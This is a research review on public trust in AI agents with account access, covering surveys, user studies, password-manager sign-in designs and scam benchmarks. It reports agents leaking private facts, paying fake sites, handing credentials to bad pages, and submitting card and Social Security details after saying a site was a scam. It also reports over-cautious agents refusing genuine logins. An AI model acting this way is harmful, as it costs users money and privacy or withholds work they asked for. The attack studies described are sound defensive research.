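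The researchers suggest that a general tendency to trust machines may explain why some people delegated so much more than others. They did not measure trust, so their study does not test the framework's prediction. Self-confidence, curiosity or a dislike of typing could produce the same pattern. Most participants in the permission study also shared data at a fairly similar rate across areas such as travel, finance and health. But if trust in AI were the main reason for that consistency, it should have affected their choices more than Wu and colleagues found.

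People who ignored the assistant did not lose much. Tasks took about 48 seconds on average with the ordinary pages, 52 when people could choose whether to use the assistant and 47 when they were told to use it, and these differences were not reliable. People who were told to use it needed about six clicks per task compared with ten, but saving four clicks would not justify even a small risk to a bank account.

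### Misbehaviour that users miss

Approval protects people only if they notice what they are approving. In the chat experiment, the agents that could use private facts revealed or tried to reveal at least one in every conversation. Of the 150 people with such an agent, 37% didn't notice any sensitive information in its messages, although they had named the facts themselves less than half an hour earlier. Among those who did notice and could edit the messages, 89% removed something. Most of these people cared about the disclosure, so in this case noticing it mattered more than willingness to object.

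*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower detection rate among 303 people whose agents misbehaved during everyday and professional tasks. With only a general disclaimer, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% with a persistent warning and 25% with an interactive one. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

Even people with low trust in the agent during a task noticed a problem only 23% of the time, compared with 7% for people with high trust. This fits the framework's prediction that excess trust leads to misuse, though noticing a problem could also have lowered people's trust. Trust before the tasks was less clearly linked to noticing problems. People who started with low and high trust noticed problems equally often, about 8% of the time, but in another comparison the people who noticed something had started with slightly lower trust than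 those who did not (3.68 and 3.96 out of 5).

This makes it even harder to learn from experience whether an agent deserves access. If an agent has a 0.5% risk of misusing access each time it is used, a user who notices all misuse has about a 61% chance of seeing none in 100 uses. If users notice only 8.6% of misuse, that chance rises to about 96%. For an agent with a 0.05% risk, it is more than 99%, so experience would barely distinguish the two agents. A stolen payment would probably appear on a bank statement eventually, but a user might never find out that an agent had passed on their passport number.

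## What people say they would let agents access, and what they do

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, including people who would never volunteer to try an agent. But few surveys ask about logins, so willingness to hand over tasks, money or personal data has to serve as a proxy for willingness to give account access. Evidence of what people do comes mostly from workplaces, and companies that sell security software collected much of it.

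### Trust and the wish to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, the most direct survey test of the framework. Participants said how much of each of nine tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each task came from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance or mental health. About 15% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

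People were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. Personal finance divided them, with the third-highest share who wanted to delegate everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted to delegate nothing (19%).

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted an AI agent to complete each task. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, also on a five-point scale, after accounting for privacy worries, expected savings, experience and other factors. Someone who rated their trust at 4 would therefore want to delegate almost one point more than someone who rated it at 2, for example "a lot" rather than "a moderate amount".

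This is a much clearer link than Wu and colleagues found between trust and permission to use personal data. The difference may be that Wu and colleagues asked about trust in AI tools in general, while Wheeler and colleagues asked about trust in an agent for a particular task. In Wheeler's study, too, people's general attitude to AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included their trust in the agent. To predict account access, researchers should probably ask about a specific agent and a specific task.

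The result still does not show that trust predicts access. Participants said how much they wanted to delegate before they rated their trust, so some may have chosen a rating that matched their first answer. They rated only their trust that the agent would complete the task. A traveller could trust an agent to find the right flight and still not want to give it their airline password. The participants were also unusually keen on AI, with 62% positive about it and 88% considering themselves at least moderately knowledgeable.

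Wheeler and colleagues found that privacy worries made no detectable difference to how much people wanted to delegate. This may still be consistent with the behavior of the Chinese users who kept agents out of their accounts because they feared for their passwords, since Wheeler and colleagues asked about companies sharing data and working out people's preferences, not about stolen logins. They also estimated one average effect across all nine areas, which could have hidden a strong effect in finance. And if privacy worries reduce delegation by reducing trust, that effect won't show up in an analysis that holds trust constant.

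Participants who wanted any help from AI described in their own words how it should work. Some wanted the final say, like the person who told an AI scheduling appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 9% of the answers explicitly mentioned approval, review or control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. People may assume they will have the final say, or they may not think about it until someone asks.

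### Money and personal data

Market researchers do ask people what they would let AI agents access, usually for shopping. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested.

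Those two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of adults must both use an agent every week and be uncomfortable giving it their card. Their distrust limits what an agent can do but doesn't stop them from using one.

The 68% probably includes many people who only chat with an AI. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that only 16% of people in 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. The two firms surveyed different countries, but a gap that large suggests their respondents were thinking of different kinds of AI use.

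Among SEON's respondents, 38% would share their location with an agent and 34% their calendar, but only 15% would share financial information, and 32% would share nothing. The same percentage don't use an agent every week. These could be the same people, but the published figures don't show how far the two groups overlap.

Of SEON's respondents, 43% were not confident that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate. Someone might trust an agent completely and still refuse a request because it could come from a fraudster imitating the agent. The theory of trust in automation hardly covers this reason for refusal.

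Other surveys show that people's answers depend heavily on what they imagine the agent doing. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, draws on a survey of 2,299 American adults. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, describes a consumer survey by Okta, which sells login security. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, reports figures from the consulting firm Accenture.

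| What the AI would do | Share in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Help with shopping, in general | 70% | PYMNTS |
| Act for the person, who can approve or undo the action | Over 50% for most uses | Pogorelec |
| Make final decisions and act, or handle routine matters | 37% | Pogorelec |
| Choose a purchase within set limits, leaving the person to pay | 32% | Chain Store Age |
| Shop and pay without the person | 9% | Chain Store Age |

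The samples and wording differ, so the exact size of each gap means little, but support is clearly lower when the agent has more freedom and the person has less chance to step in. The most useful comparison is between the two Okta rows, because both come from the same survey. The difference between them is consistent with the experiments in which people wanted to check an email before an agent sent it.

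Accenture's results also show that a general statement of trust may reveal little about the access people would allow. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026) reported that 74% of consumers trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. But only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase without their approval. Both answers can be true, since few people would let a best friend shop unsupervised with their credit card.

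YouGov surveyed 2,080 UK adults in June 2026 for ACI Worldwide, a payments company. According to Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026), 19% trusted agents to follow their guidance when making everyday purchases, compared with 55% who trusted a human expert. Wheeler's participants, who had all used AI, rated agents only slightly lower than human workers, at 3.02 compared with 3.41 out of 5.

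Among the survey sponsors, Accenture and EY advise companies on adopting AI and benefit if agents look popular, while SEON and Riskified sell fraud prevention and benefit if agents look risky. In Riskified's survey, 55% of consumers were uncomfortable with agents making purchases for them. That is close to SEON's 50%, but both companies have the same reason to want a high figure.

Riskified also found that 46.5% of people did not trust any company to manage purchases for them. Some people who avoided password managers said they might accept one from Apple or Google. A familiar brand could persuade them, but not someone who trusts no company to manage their purchases. MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026) reports a related concern among shoppers that agents may not act in their best interest. In Lee and See's terms, this is distrust of an agent's purpose.

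### Who pays for a mistake

Some of what these surveys record as distrust may be uncertainty about who would pay if something went wrong. Among SEON's respondents with an opinion, 65% thought the company behind an agent should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction the agent completed, and only 14% thought they themselves should. Google tells users of its browser agent that they are responsible for what it does, so many people may expect protection they won't get.

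In *The Delegation Contract*, a study by the market research firm Blackbox, only 39% of consumers trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake. Blackbox describes people's wish to approve each step as a kind of insurance, because people who are unsure who will cover a loss try to prevent it themselves.

SEON also asked what would increase people's trust. Half chose human support if something went wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Both would reduce the harm from an agent misusing an account, much as the bank's refund did in the example of the 2,000-dollar loss, but neither would make misuse less likely. A company could therefore persuade many people to grant access without changing their opinion of its agent. But 23% said nothing would increase their trust.

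### Age and experience

In SEON's survey, Millennials were less likely than both younger and older generations to be uncomfortable with an agent using their card. 34% of them were uncomfortable, compared with 47% of Gen Z, 52% of Gen X and 65% of Boomers. Willingness to share financial information was 23% among Millennials, 22% among Gen Z and 4% among Boomers. Women were more likely than men to be uncomfortable with an agent using their card (56% to 43%).

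Age may partly be a proxy for confidence in spotting fraud. Among Boomers, 61% had little or no confidence that they could recognise a legitimate request from an agent, compared with 28% of Millennials. The Boomers' caution may be reasonable, since people who can't recognise a false request have good reason to refuse requests in general. The Millennials' greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean they are better at spotting fraud. When Li and colleagues had agents misbehave, technical experts noticed no more often than anyone else.

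Okta found that younger people and early adopters of technology were more willing to let AI make decisions. Blackbox found that late adopters were less likely to trust the rules meant to protect them (26%, compared with 39% overall). *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that experience with AI and being under pressure predict who will be ready for an agent first.

The kind of experience people have with AI seems to matter. In Wheeler's study, people who had already used AI for a particular task rated their desire to delegate it 0.16 points higher, about a third of the effect of one extra point of trust. How often they used chatbots in general made no detectable difference. Trying AI on a task could make people more willing to delegate it, as Lee and See's theory predicts, but it is equally possible that people first try AI on the tasks they most want to get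 rid of.

Many people seem to want to start small. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase, such as reordering household supplies, would make them more comfortable letting an agent act alone, provided it came with protections such as an instant override. Some of Klivan's password manager users similarly stored their least important passwords first. But people would learn little about the risk of rare misuse from a run of successful orders.

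### Reports of falling trust in 2026

In June 2026, Hale described trust in agents as still rising. By October, McConvey (2026) was reporting in *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* that it was falling.

Americans' attitudes to AI as a whole did worsen in 2026, after two years of improvement, according to a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. The change was strongest among young adults, who are otherwise among the most willing to use agents. But Gallup asked about matters such as AI's effect on jobs and how businesses use it, and someone who fears for their job may be happy to let an agent book a flight. Wheeler and colleagues also found that general attitudes hardly mattered once they accounted for trust in the agent, which is another reason not to read Gallup's result as a fall in willingness to grant access.

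To show that incidents reduced trust in agents, researchers would need to ask comparable people the same question before and after the incidents, and find a larger drop in trust among those who had heard about them. Even then, people might rate agents lower without changing what they do, as the study of language-model errors showed. There is reasonably good evidence that people have cooled toward AI in general, but not that this is connected to the incidents or affects account access.

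### Chatbot users and non-users

Surveys of agent users can't show why other people don't use agents. *AI is from the devil*, a 2025 paper by Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, surveyed 422 people, including 121 non-users, about chatbots such as ChatGPT. The title quotes one participant, but only 10% of the 103 non-users whose reasons the researchers classified mentioned a lack of trust, while 65% had no need or opportunity to use a chatbot.

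People who don't use password managers cited distrust or security concerns much more often than people who don't use chatbots, at 24% to 46% when they answered in their own words. A chatbot doesn't require anyone to hand over all their passwords, so there is less to distrust. An agent that needs to sign in to accounts is more like a password manager in this respect, so distrust may be a more common reason for refusing one.

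Three-quarters of the non-users were at least moderately worried about a chatbot service having data on their physical health, compared with about half of the people who used only such services. Yet few non-users gave worry as their reason for not using one. If the researchers had measured only worry and use, they would have found the link that the framework predicts and might have concluded that distrust kept people away. The same could happen in a study of agents and account access.

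About 32 of 260 chatbot users (12%) had ever shared account credentials with a chatbot. The share who never had was 92% among the 138 who used only online services and 83% among the 122 who also ran a chatbot on their own computer. The low overall figure doesn't necessarily reflect caution, because people rarely have a reason to give a password to a chatbot that can't sign in to anything.

People who also ran their own chatbot were about as worried as those who didn't about online services having their data, but they were twice as likely to have shared credentials with one. Over 70% of them used these services at least once a day, compared with about 42% of the others. Frequent use creates more occasions to share a password, and in this study sharing was more closely associated with frequent use than with worry.

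People did not predict their own behaviour very reliably either. When asked what would make them stop using chatbots, 53% gave privacy reasons. Zufferey and colleagues point out that many were still using the services even though the conditions they named, such as a service storing their personal data, may already apply.

### Passwords given to AI tools at work

People have stronger reasons to give AI a login at work, where they need one to reach their files, messages and customer records. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 492 office workers in seven countries. When asked what they had entered, uploaded or shared with an AI tool or agent in the past six months, 16% chose login credentials and passwords.

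Okta says that employees "routinely" share this information, but someone who did it once in six months would count. The question also doesn't separate people who deliberately delegated access, for example by giving an agent a login so that it could update customer records, from people who pasted in code without noticing that it contained a password. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the share among all workers is presumably lower.

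The figure was higher among people who used AI tools without their employer's approval. They made up 52% of the sample, and more than 20% of them had shared credentials. It follows that among everyone else the share was at most about 12%. (Of the 492 workers, about 79 had shared credentials. At least 51 of these were among the 256 who used unapproved tools, which leaves no more than 28 among the other 236.)

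Trust doesn't seem to be the main reason people use unapproved tools. When asked why they did, 80% said their own accounts were easier to use, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Okta didn't ask separately why people shared passwords, but convenience and habit may explain that too. The account also usually belongs to the employer, which would bear most of the loss if something went wrong, so even a worker who distrusts an agent might give it a company login to save ten minutes.

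Dashlane, which sells password managers, makes a similar claim in *Misplaced Trust*, based on a larger survey of 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the United States, Britain and France. The company says employees are giving AI agents "the keys to their work accounts", often without security staff knowing. In *'The risks of AI spread faster'*, Moore (2026) reports that some employees hand over passwords as well as logins to make their jobs easier.

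Dashlane's announcement *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) gives most prominence to its finding that 72% of businesses had a security incident related to agents' credentials or access in the past year. This is a share of businesses, not workers, so it could include a company with 5,000 careful employees and one careless one.

Okta and Dashlane sell products meant to solve the problem they describe, so they have an interest in making it look large. The workers had a reason to underreport it, because many were admitting to something their employer might punish. It is hard to say which bias is stronger. Still, Okta's 16% is close to the 12% that Zufferey and colleagues, who were not selling security products, found among chatbot users.

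### Agents that use an employee's access

Software records don't depend on what people will admit to. Nudge Security, which sells software that tracks the applications a company's employees use, examined anonymised records from its customers. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes how employees now build agents inside ordinary office software such as project trackers. Some of these agents have their own accounts, but many use the access of the employee who set them up. For example, an agent that a sales manager builds in the customer database using the manager's own access can reach every record the manager can.

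Organisations with any agents had a median of seven, and about 44% of those organisations had more than ten. At least one Anthropic product was connected to company systems in 74% of organisations, and at least one OpenAI product in 67%. Most of these connections are OAuth tokens that let an AI tool read an employee's email or files.

These figures show that access delegation has reached most of Nudge's customers, but they are weak evidence of how many employees do it. Suppose every organisation has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 0.135% chance of connecting an Anthropic product. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The same result could therefore come from companies where hardly anyone had connected anything or where almost everyone had. Nudge's customers may also be unusual, since they were concerned enough about such connections to pay for monitoring.

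The records are more informative about what happens after people grant access. Such a token lasts until someone revokes it, and according to Markovic it often remains long after the employee has stopped using the tool. An agent may also keep its access when the person who built it changes jobs within the company. Some of the access AI has is therefore left over from an earlier decision. A former user who no longer trusts a tool may still be letting it read their email, because revoking access takes effort and they see no harm in leaving it.

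Trust is hard to infer from usage records, since a count of open connections would include people who had forgotten about them. Counting what agents do with the connections is also difficult, because company logs often record an agent's actions as those of the employee whose access it uses.

### Bank passwords in budgeting apps

Long before AI agents, people gave budgeting apps their online banking usernames and passwords. The app, or another company working for it, then signed in as the customer and copied their transactions. Tens of millions of Americans connected their accounts to apps through one such company, Plaid, although banks had told customers for years never to share their passwords.

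Many of them may not have realised what they were doing. Customers sued Plaid, alleging that its login screens imitated those of their banks, so people thought they were signing in to the bank. They also alleged that Plaid collected more data than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but settled for 58 million dollars, and a federal court approved the settlement in 2022. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but surveys by The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own, found that most users of financial apps did not fully understand who could collect or store their data. The banks had an interest in that result because they were competing with the apps.

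If the customers' account is right, they didn't know Plaid was involved, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they trusted it. They trusted the bank whose name was on the screen, or the app they wanted to use. Similarly, if an agent asks for access through a familiar company's sign-in page, a high rate of acceptance might reflect trust in Google or the airline. People might refuse if they understood that the agent's session would stay open.

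The case also suggests that the reluctance people report in surveys may not last once a product is useful enough. Only 15% of SEON's respondents said they would share financial information with an agent, but many people who would once have refused to share it with an app later connected their bank accounts to one. The comparison is limited because a budgeting app mainly reads transactions, while an agent with access to the same account could also move money.

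### Attitudes compared with behaviour

According to EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, people say they don't trust AI but use it anyway. For agents that act on people's behalf, though, EY's numbers are consistent with people avoiding agents they distrust. If 16% of people have used such an agent, 84% have not, and everyone who distrusts agents could be among that 84%.

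Comparisons between surveys also give no sign that people grant agents far more access than they say they would. About 9% of Accenture's respondents would let an agent shop and pay without their involvement, and EY found that 10% had used an agent to buy something. In SEON's survey, 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 16% of Okta's workers had given an AI tool a login or password. The close match is partly luck, because the surveys covered different people in different countries and used different questions. To find out whether individuals act against their own stated distrust, researchers would have to ask the same people about both their distrust and their behavior.

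The clearest mismatches between what people say and do are narrower. At least 18% of American adults in SEON's survey use an agent weekly but are uncomfortable giving it their card, so a general measure of use would miss their distrust. Heavier users in Zufferey's study shared credentials more often but were no less worried. At work, access often remains after the use that justified it ends. Distrust affects which access people give in the first case, but frequent use seems to matter more than distrust in the second, and neglect in the third.

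Half of American adults are uncomfortable with an agent using their card, while between 12% and 16% of people who use AI have given it a credential. These percentages don't show that under-delegation is more common than over-delegation, because many refusals are sensible. About 12% of adults would be under-delegating if a quarter of those uncomfortable adults would refuse a card payment that was worth the risk, and 5% would be if only a tenth would refuse. None of the surveys estimated the benefits and risks for the people who refused.

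Typing a password into a chat is easier to call a mistake than giving an agent access at all, because even when the agent should have access, there is often a safer way to provide it, such as a token or a login filled in from a password vault. Excessive access would be even more common, perhaps by a wide margin, if forgotten tokens were included, but nobody has counted the people who have them.

Of these studies, only the one by Wu and colleagues measured both sharing too much and sharing too little against the same standard. Most people made both errors with the study's imaginary assistant, but they shared too much far more often.

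## How safe agents are with people's logins

Refusing to give an agent access is under-delegation only if the access would have been worth the risk, and the surveys didn't measure that risk. An agent with a login can cause harm by leaking the password to a criminal or by doing something damaging inside the account. Password manager companies have focused on protecting the password. Security researchers have sent agents to fraudulent websites to see what they hand over and pay for.

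### How a password manager signs in for an agent

1Password has introduced vault-filled login in stages. In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) announced an early version in October 2025 for customers of Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents. Wang wrote that agents kept stopping at login pages and that users often gave them passwords to keep them going, but offered no figures. A version for Claude, announced in *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), followed in July 2026. That October, 1Password began rolling out versions for Meta's Muse and a product called Grok Bot.

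1Password has described the Claude version in the most detail. A traveller who wants Claude to change a flight first pairs Claude with 1Password, which takes one confirmation. 1Password uses the Mac's security checks to verify that the requesting program is Anthropic's. Each new agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys, so one session can't use a login that the traveller approved for another.

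When Claude reaches the airline's login page, it sends 1Password a request that names the site and may include a reason. 1Password uses the request only to find matching logins and doesn't treat its contents as verified, since a scammer might have misled Claude. The request appears in 1Password's desktop app with the matching login already selected. The traveller can approve that login, choose another or refuse, and confirms the choice with a fingerprint or similar check.

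1Password's browser extension then checks the page's address, as usual, before filling in the password. Claude stops reading the page while this happens and resumes only after 1Password has submitted the form and checked whether it went through. If the sign-in fails, 1Password first clears the boxes, so Claude never returns to a page with the password still on it. The extension also hides its buttons while an agent controls the tab, because the agent could otherwise click them and fill in a login that nobody had approved.

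The Browserbase version works much the same way, except that the browser runs on a remote computer. According to 1Password, the approved login travels there encrypted, and a copy of the extension fills it in. With Claude, the password stays on the user's Mac until it goes to the website.

### What the approval covers

This design removes several ways a password could leak. The model can't reveal a password it never receives, even if a web page is written to trick it into doing so, and no copy remains in the chat history. The address check also works when both the traveller and the agent mistake a copy of the airline's page for the real one.

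1Password lists other risks that remain. Malicious software on the user's Mac could interfere with the process. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, although the user would still have to approve each one. Once the form is submitted, the website has the password, as it would if the user had typed it. The most important risk for the traveller is still what Claude does once signed in, which is limited only by Anthropic's and the airline's safeguards. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* warns that browser agents still carry risk and tells users to read each prompt before approving it.

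How well the prompts protect people depends on how often they appear and whether people read them. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that Claude can work across several sites without asking at every step, probably because users can approve several logins in one prompt. For the agents it added in October, 1Password says only that how often users are asked for approval may vary. More prompts aren't necessarily safer, since people who see them constantly may stop reading them.

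Google's version also keeps the password from the model but relies more on a single decision by the user. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that the user had to authorise Chrome's agent to use Google Password Manager. Google keeps that permission for a site until the user removes it, so someone who agreed in March might not think about it again when the agent signs in that November.

Bitwarden, another password manager, was at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it released an early test version of tools for building agents that ask for logins, and said they weren't ready for real use. The tools let a user approve access to a specific login, and send the login to the agent in encrypted form. This is a weaker promise than 1Password's, because encrypting a password on the way doesn't stop a model from seeing it when it arrives.

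These are the companies' own descriptions of their products. The security tests below don't measure how well vault-filled login protects people, because the agents in those tests held the passwords and personal details themselves. The tests measure the danger that vault-filled login is meant to remove.

### Scams that ask for money and scams that ask for passwords

In the most recent large test, *ScamWorld* (November 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites that victims and authorities had reported, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. They gave agents ordinary errands on these sites, such as booking a rental. Nothing left the researchers' computers, so no real money was at stake. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the last step the scammer wanted, such as making a payment.

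The agents used six current models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of being deceived, at 11% of the scam sites, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 at 18% and Kimi K3 at 23% among the others reported here, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest, at 35%. The companies' most capable models might do better, but we can't estimate by how much from these results.

Agents went ahead on 28% of the scam sites that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord and then sent it, although the page said it wouldn't count towards the rent. When the user's instructions included a password, a one-time code or a recovery phrase, no agent submitted it to a scam site.

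*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) found in October that agents gave away passwords far more often when someone had told them to sign in. This weakens the earlier evidence that people who fear an agent will give away their password are worrying about the wrong thing. The researchers gave seven models a link and the account details for a made-up bank, shop or other service, and asked them to log in. Half of the links were genuine, and the others had something wrong with the address or the connection, such as a misspelled name. In a second version of the test, the agent only had to sort an inbox containing one genuine or fraudulent message that asked for a login.

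| Model | Told to log in: gave details to a bad page | Told to log in: didn't log in at a genuine page | Sorting an inbox: gave details to a bad page | Sorting an inbox: didn't log in at a genuine page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 14% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31% | 7% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 0.1% | 9% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 13% | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 9% | 20% | 59% |
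| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 3% | 40% | 44% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old, gave details to 77% of the bad pages when told to log in.

Ahmed and colleagues treat the results in the last column as a drawback of caution, because the agent left a genuine request unanswered. But leaving such a request unanswered isn't always a mistake, since someone who asks an agent to sort their email may not want it to sign in anywhere.

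### Why the same model does well and badly

GPT-5.6 Luna was tested on both ScamWorld and CredLeakBench. It fell for 6% of the credential-stealing sites in ScamWorld, but in CredLeakBench it gave login details to 50% of the bad pages when told to log in. The tests differed in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is where the warning signs appeared. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that every ScamWorld scam site showed a clue on the page before the final step. In CredLeakBench, the page could look normal, and the agent had to notice that the address or connection was wrong.

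Agents seem to pay little attention to web addresses. Hiding the address from three of the models in ScamWorld barely changed how often they were deceived. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that agents rarely check where a link leads unless prompted, and treat a link from the user as already approved. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the official address and told it to compare that with the link, it entered details on 22% of the bad pages, down from 72%, and completed more of the genuine logins.

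A password manager makes the same comparison automatically, whether or not the agent does. Letting it fill in logins therefore protects people where these agents are weakest. It doesn't prevent the payments in ScamWorld, because an agent properly signed in to a shopping account can still send money to a fraudster.

The CredLeakBench figures overstate how often agents send login details to fake sites. In an eighth of the bad cases, the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so someone on the same network might be able to read the password. Claude Opus 4.8 sent login details in 91% of these cases when told to log in. Excluding these cases, its overall rate would fall from 31% to about 23%.

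Deliberate attacks on agents can be much more successful than ordinary scams. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made signing in look like a necessary part of an unrelated task and obtained private information in 86% of attempts on average. Simpler attacks may also work. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes tests of twelve recent models on plain malicious sites with no hidden instructions. Some agents gave up sensitive data even after the researchers told them not to share it.

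### Recognising a scam and carrying on

An agent that recognises a scam doesn't always stop. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a made-up person's details, including a Social Security number, a payment card and a password, and sent them to 91 fraudulent sites. The four models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all older than those in ScamWorld. When given no advice about privacy, the agents gave away highly sensitive details in 73% of sessions, from 55% for Haiku to 93% for Gemini.

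The researchers then told the agents to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything. The overall rate fell to 49%. Agents still submitted sensitive details in 36% of the sessions where they had described the site as suspicious. One agent submitted a Social Security number and card details, then finished by writing that it strongly suspected a scam.

That 36% is a share of sessions, not of agents. Suspicion did help, since the rate was 66% when the agent expressed none. If a share *s* of all sessions involved suspicion, then 36*s* + 66(1 − *s*) = 49, the overall rate, so *s* is about 0.55. Agents expressed suspicion but still gave away details in about 20% of all sessions. They gave away details without expressing suspicion in about 30%, so most of the losses came from scams they hadn't flagged.

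Newer models show the same weakness with payments. In 45% of the cases where agents in ScamWorld were deceived, they mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Most of those that voiced a concern justified continuing by citing the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. A traveller who sets a 300-dollar limit probably doesn't mean that the agent may pay a stranger a 300-dollar "release fee".

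The agents identified 97% of the scam sites when Wu, Liu and colleagues asked them directly whether each site was a scam. When the errand included a one-sentence warning that some sites might be scams, the three models given it were deceived 24 percentage points less often, but completed 3 points fewer of the genuine errands. A wary user may therefore be able to make an agent considerably safer without refusing it access.

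Warnings can also prevent genuine logins. In CredLeakBench, cautious wording from the user reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks by 51 points when it had to log in, but it also completed 47 points fewer genuine logins. An agent that protects a password by refusing to sign in anywhere is safe but not very useful, so users lose little by denying it access.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether agents could avoid a fraudulent link and still complete the task through the real website. The best model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 28% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed no information in this test but also failed to complete the task in every case.

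### From test results to everyday risk

The average deception rate in ScamWorld, 22%, applies only once an agent has reached a scam site. The risk to the user's money on each errand is the chance of reaching such a site multiplied by the chance of being deceived there.

In the earlier example, access was worthwhile if the chance of misuse was below 0.2%. If scams deceive the agent 22% of the time, access remains worthwhile as long as the agent meets a scam on less than 0.9% of errands, or about one in 110. If the agent complied half the time, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when told to log in through bad links, the limit would be one in 250. At the 2% rate for scam sites that asked for credentials, the limit would be one in ten.

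How often an agent meets a scam depends heavily on the task. A traveller who sends it straight to the airline's website runs almost no risk of this kind, while someone who asks it to find the cheapest television may run a much larger one. Wu, Liu and colleagues document a case from 2026 in which the top advertisement in a Google search led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop offered a television on wheels, with invented trust badges and a counter that made stock appear to be running out. ALDI didn't sell such a television, according to Google's own AI summary. The case didn't involve an agent, but one shopping for a user would have seen the same advertisement.

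People fall for scams too, so an agent's safety depends on how much risk it adds. If the user would also have paid the fake shop, delegating the purchase made things no worse. ScamWorld didn't test whether people would fall for the same sites. Roy and colleagues did show sixteen people a mixture of their imitation scam sites and real scam sites, but the purpose was to find out whether the imitations were convincing. Without a comparison between people and agents, it is hard to say how many refusals are mistakes.

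The tests also leave out mistakes on genuine websites, such as booking the wrong date, and the chance that a bank or card company will refund the loss. So they are better evidence of which tasks are dangerous than of the total risk of giving an agent access.

### How well distrust matches the evidence

Some distrust of agents is well founded. Half of the American adults in SEON's survey were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, and current agents did worst on payments in ScamWorld. CredLeakBench also gives people good reason not to let an agent follow a link from an email and log in.

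The evidence gives much less support for refusing every request. Letting an agent read a booking on an airline's real website exposes the user to few of these scams, particularly if a password manager fills in the login. Someone who distrusts agents equally for both jobs may trust them about the right amount on average, but their trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution.

Someone who distrusts every agent is right about an unreliable one only by luck, because they would distrust a safe one too. Most users can't easily tell safe agents from unreliable ones. Among the six models in ScamWorld, the worst was deceived about three times as often as the best, but a shopping assistant's name may not reveal which model it uses.

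People's opinions of agents may also be out of date, since any formed a year ago were about different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave away sensitive details in 55% of Roy and colleagues' sessions without privacy advice, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, was deceived on 18% of the sites in ScamWorld. The two studies used different sites and measures, so these results don't prove that Haiku improved.

### The password manager as a gate

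Only people who keep the relevant login in a password manager can use vault-filled login. The Claude version also requires a Mac, a paid Claude plan, 1Password's desktop app and both companies' browser extensions. Many people therefore can't use it, for reasons unrelated to trust.

People without a password manager can still give an agent access, but some ways are safer than others. If they type the password into the chat, the agent can pass it on to a fraudulent site, as in CredLeakBench. Signing in by hand keeps the password from the model, but the user types it into whatever page the agent has reached, and has to notice if that page is fake without a password manager to check the address. A limited token avoids both problems if the website offers one. An agent in a browser that is already signed in doesn't need the password either, but Google warns that its Gemini Spark agent, which can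 work this way, may share a user's name, contact details and files with third parties.

Suppose 100 people use a password manager and 100 don't, and 50 in each group trust an agent enough to let it sign in. Of those 50 users, 45 approve a login filled in by the password manager and five type the password into the chat. Of the 50 non-users, 20 type it into the chat, 15 sign in by hand and 15 give up because neither option appeals to them. Although the two groups trust agents equally, fewer non-users grant access (35 compared with 50), and four times as many give the agent their password.

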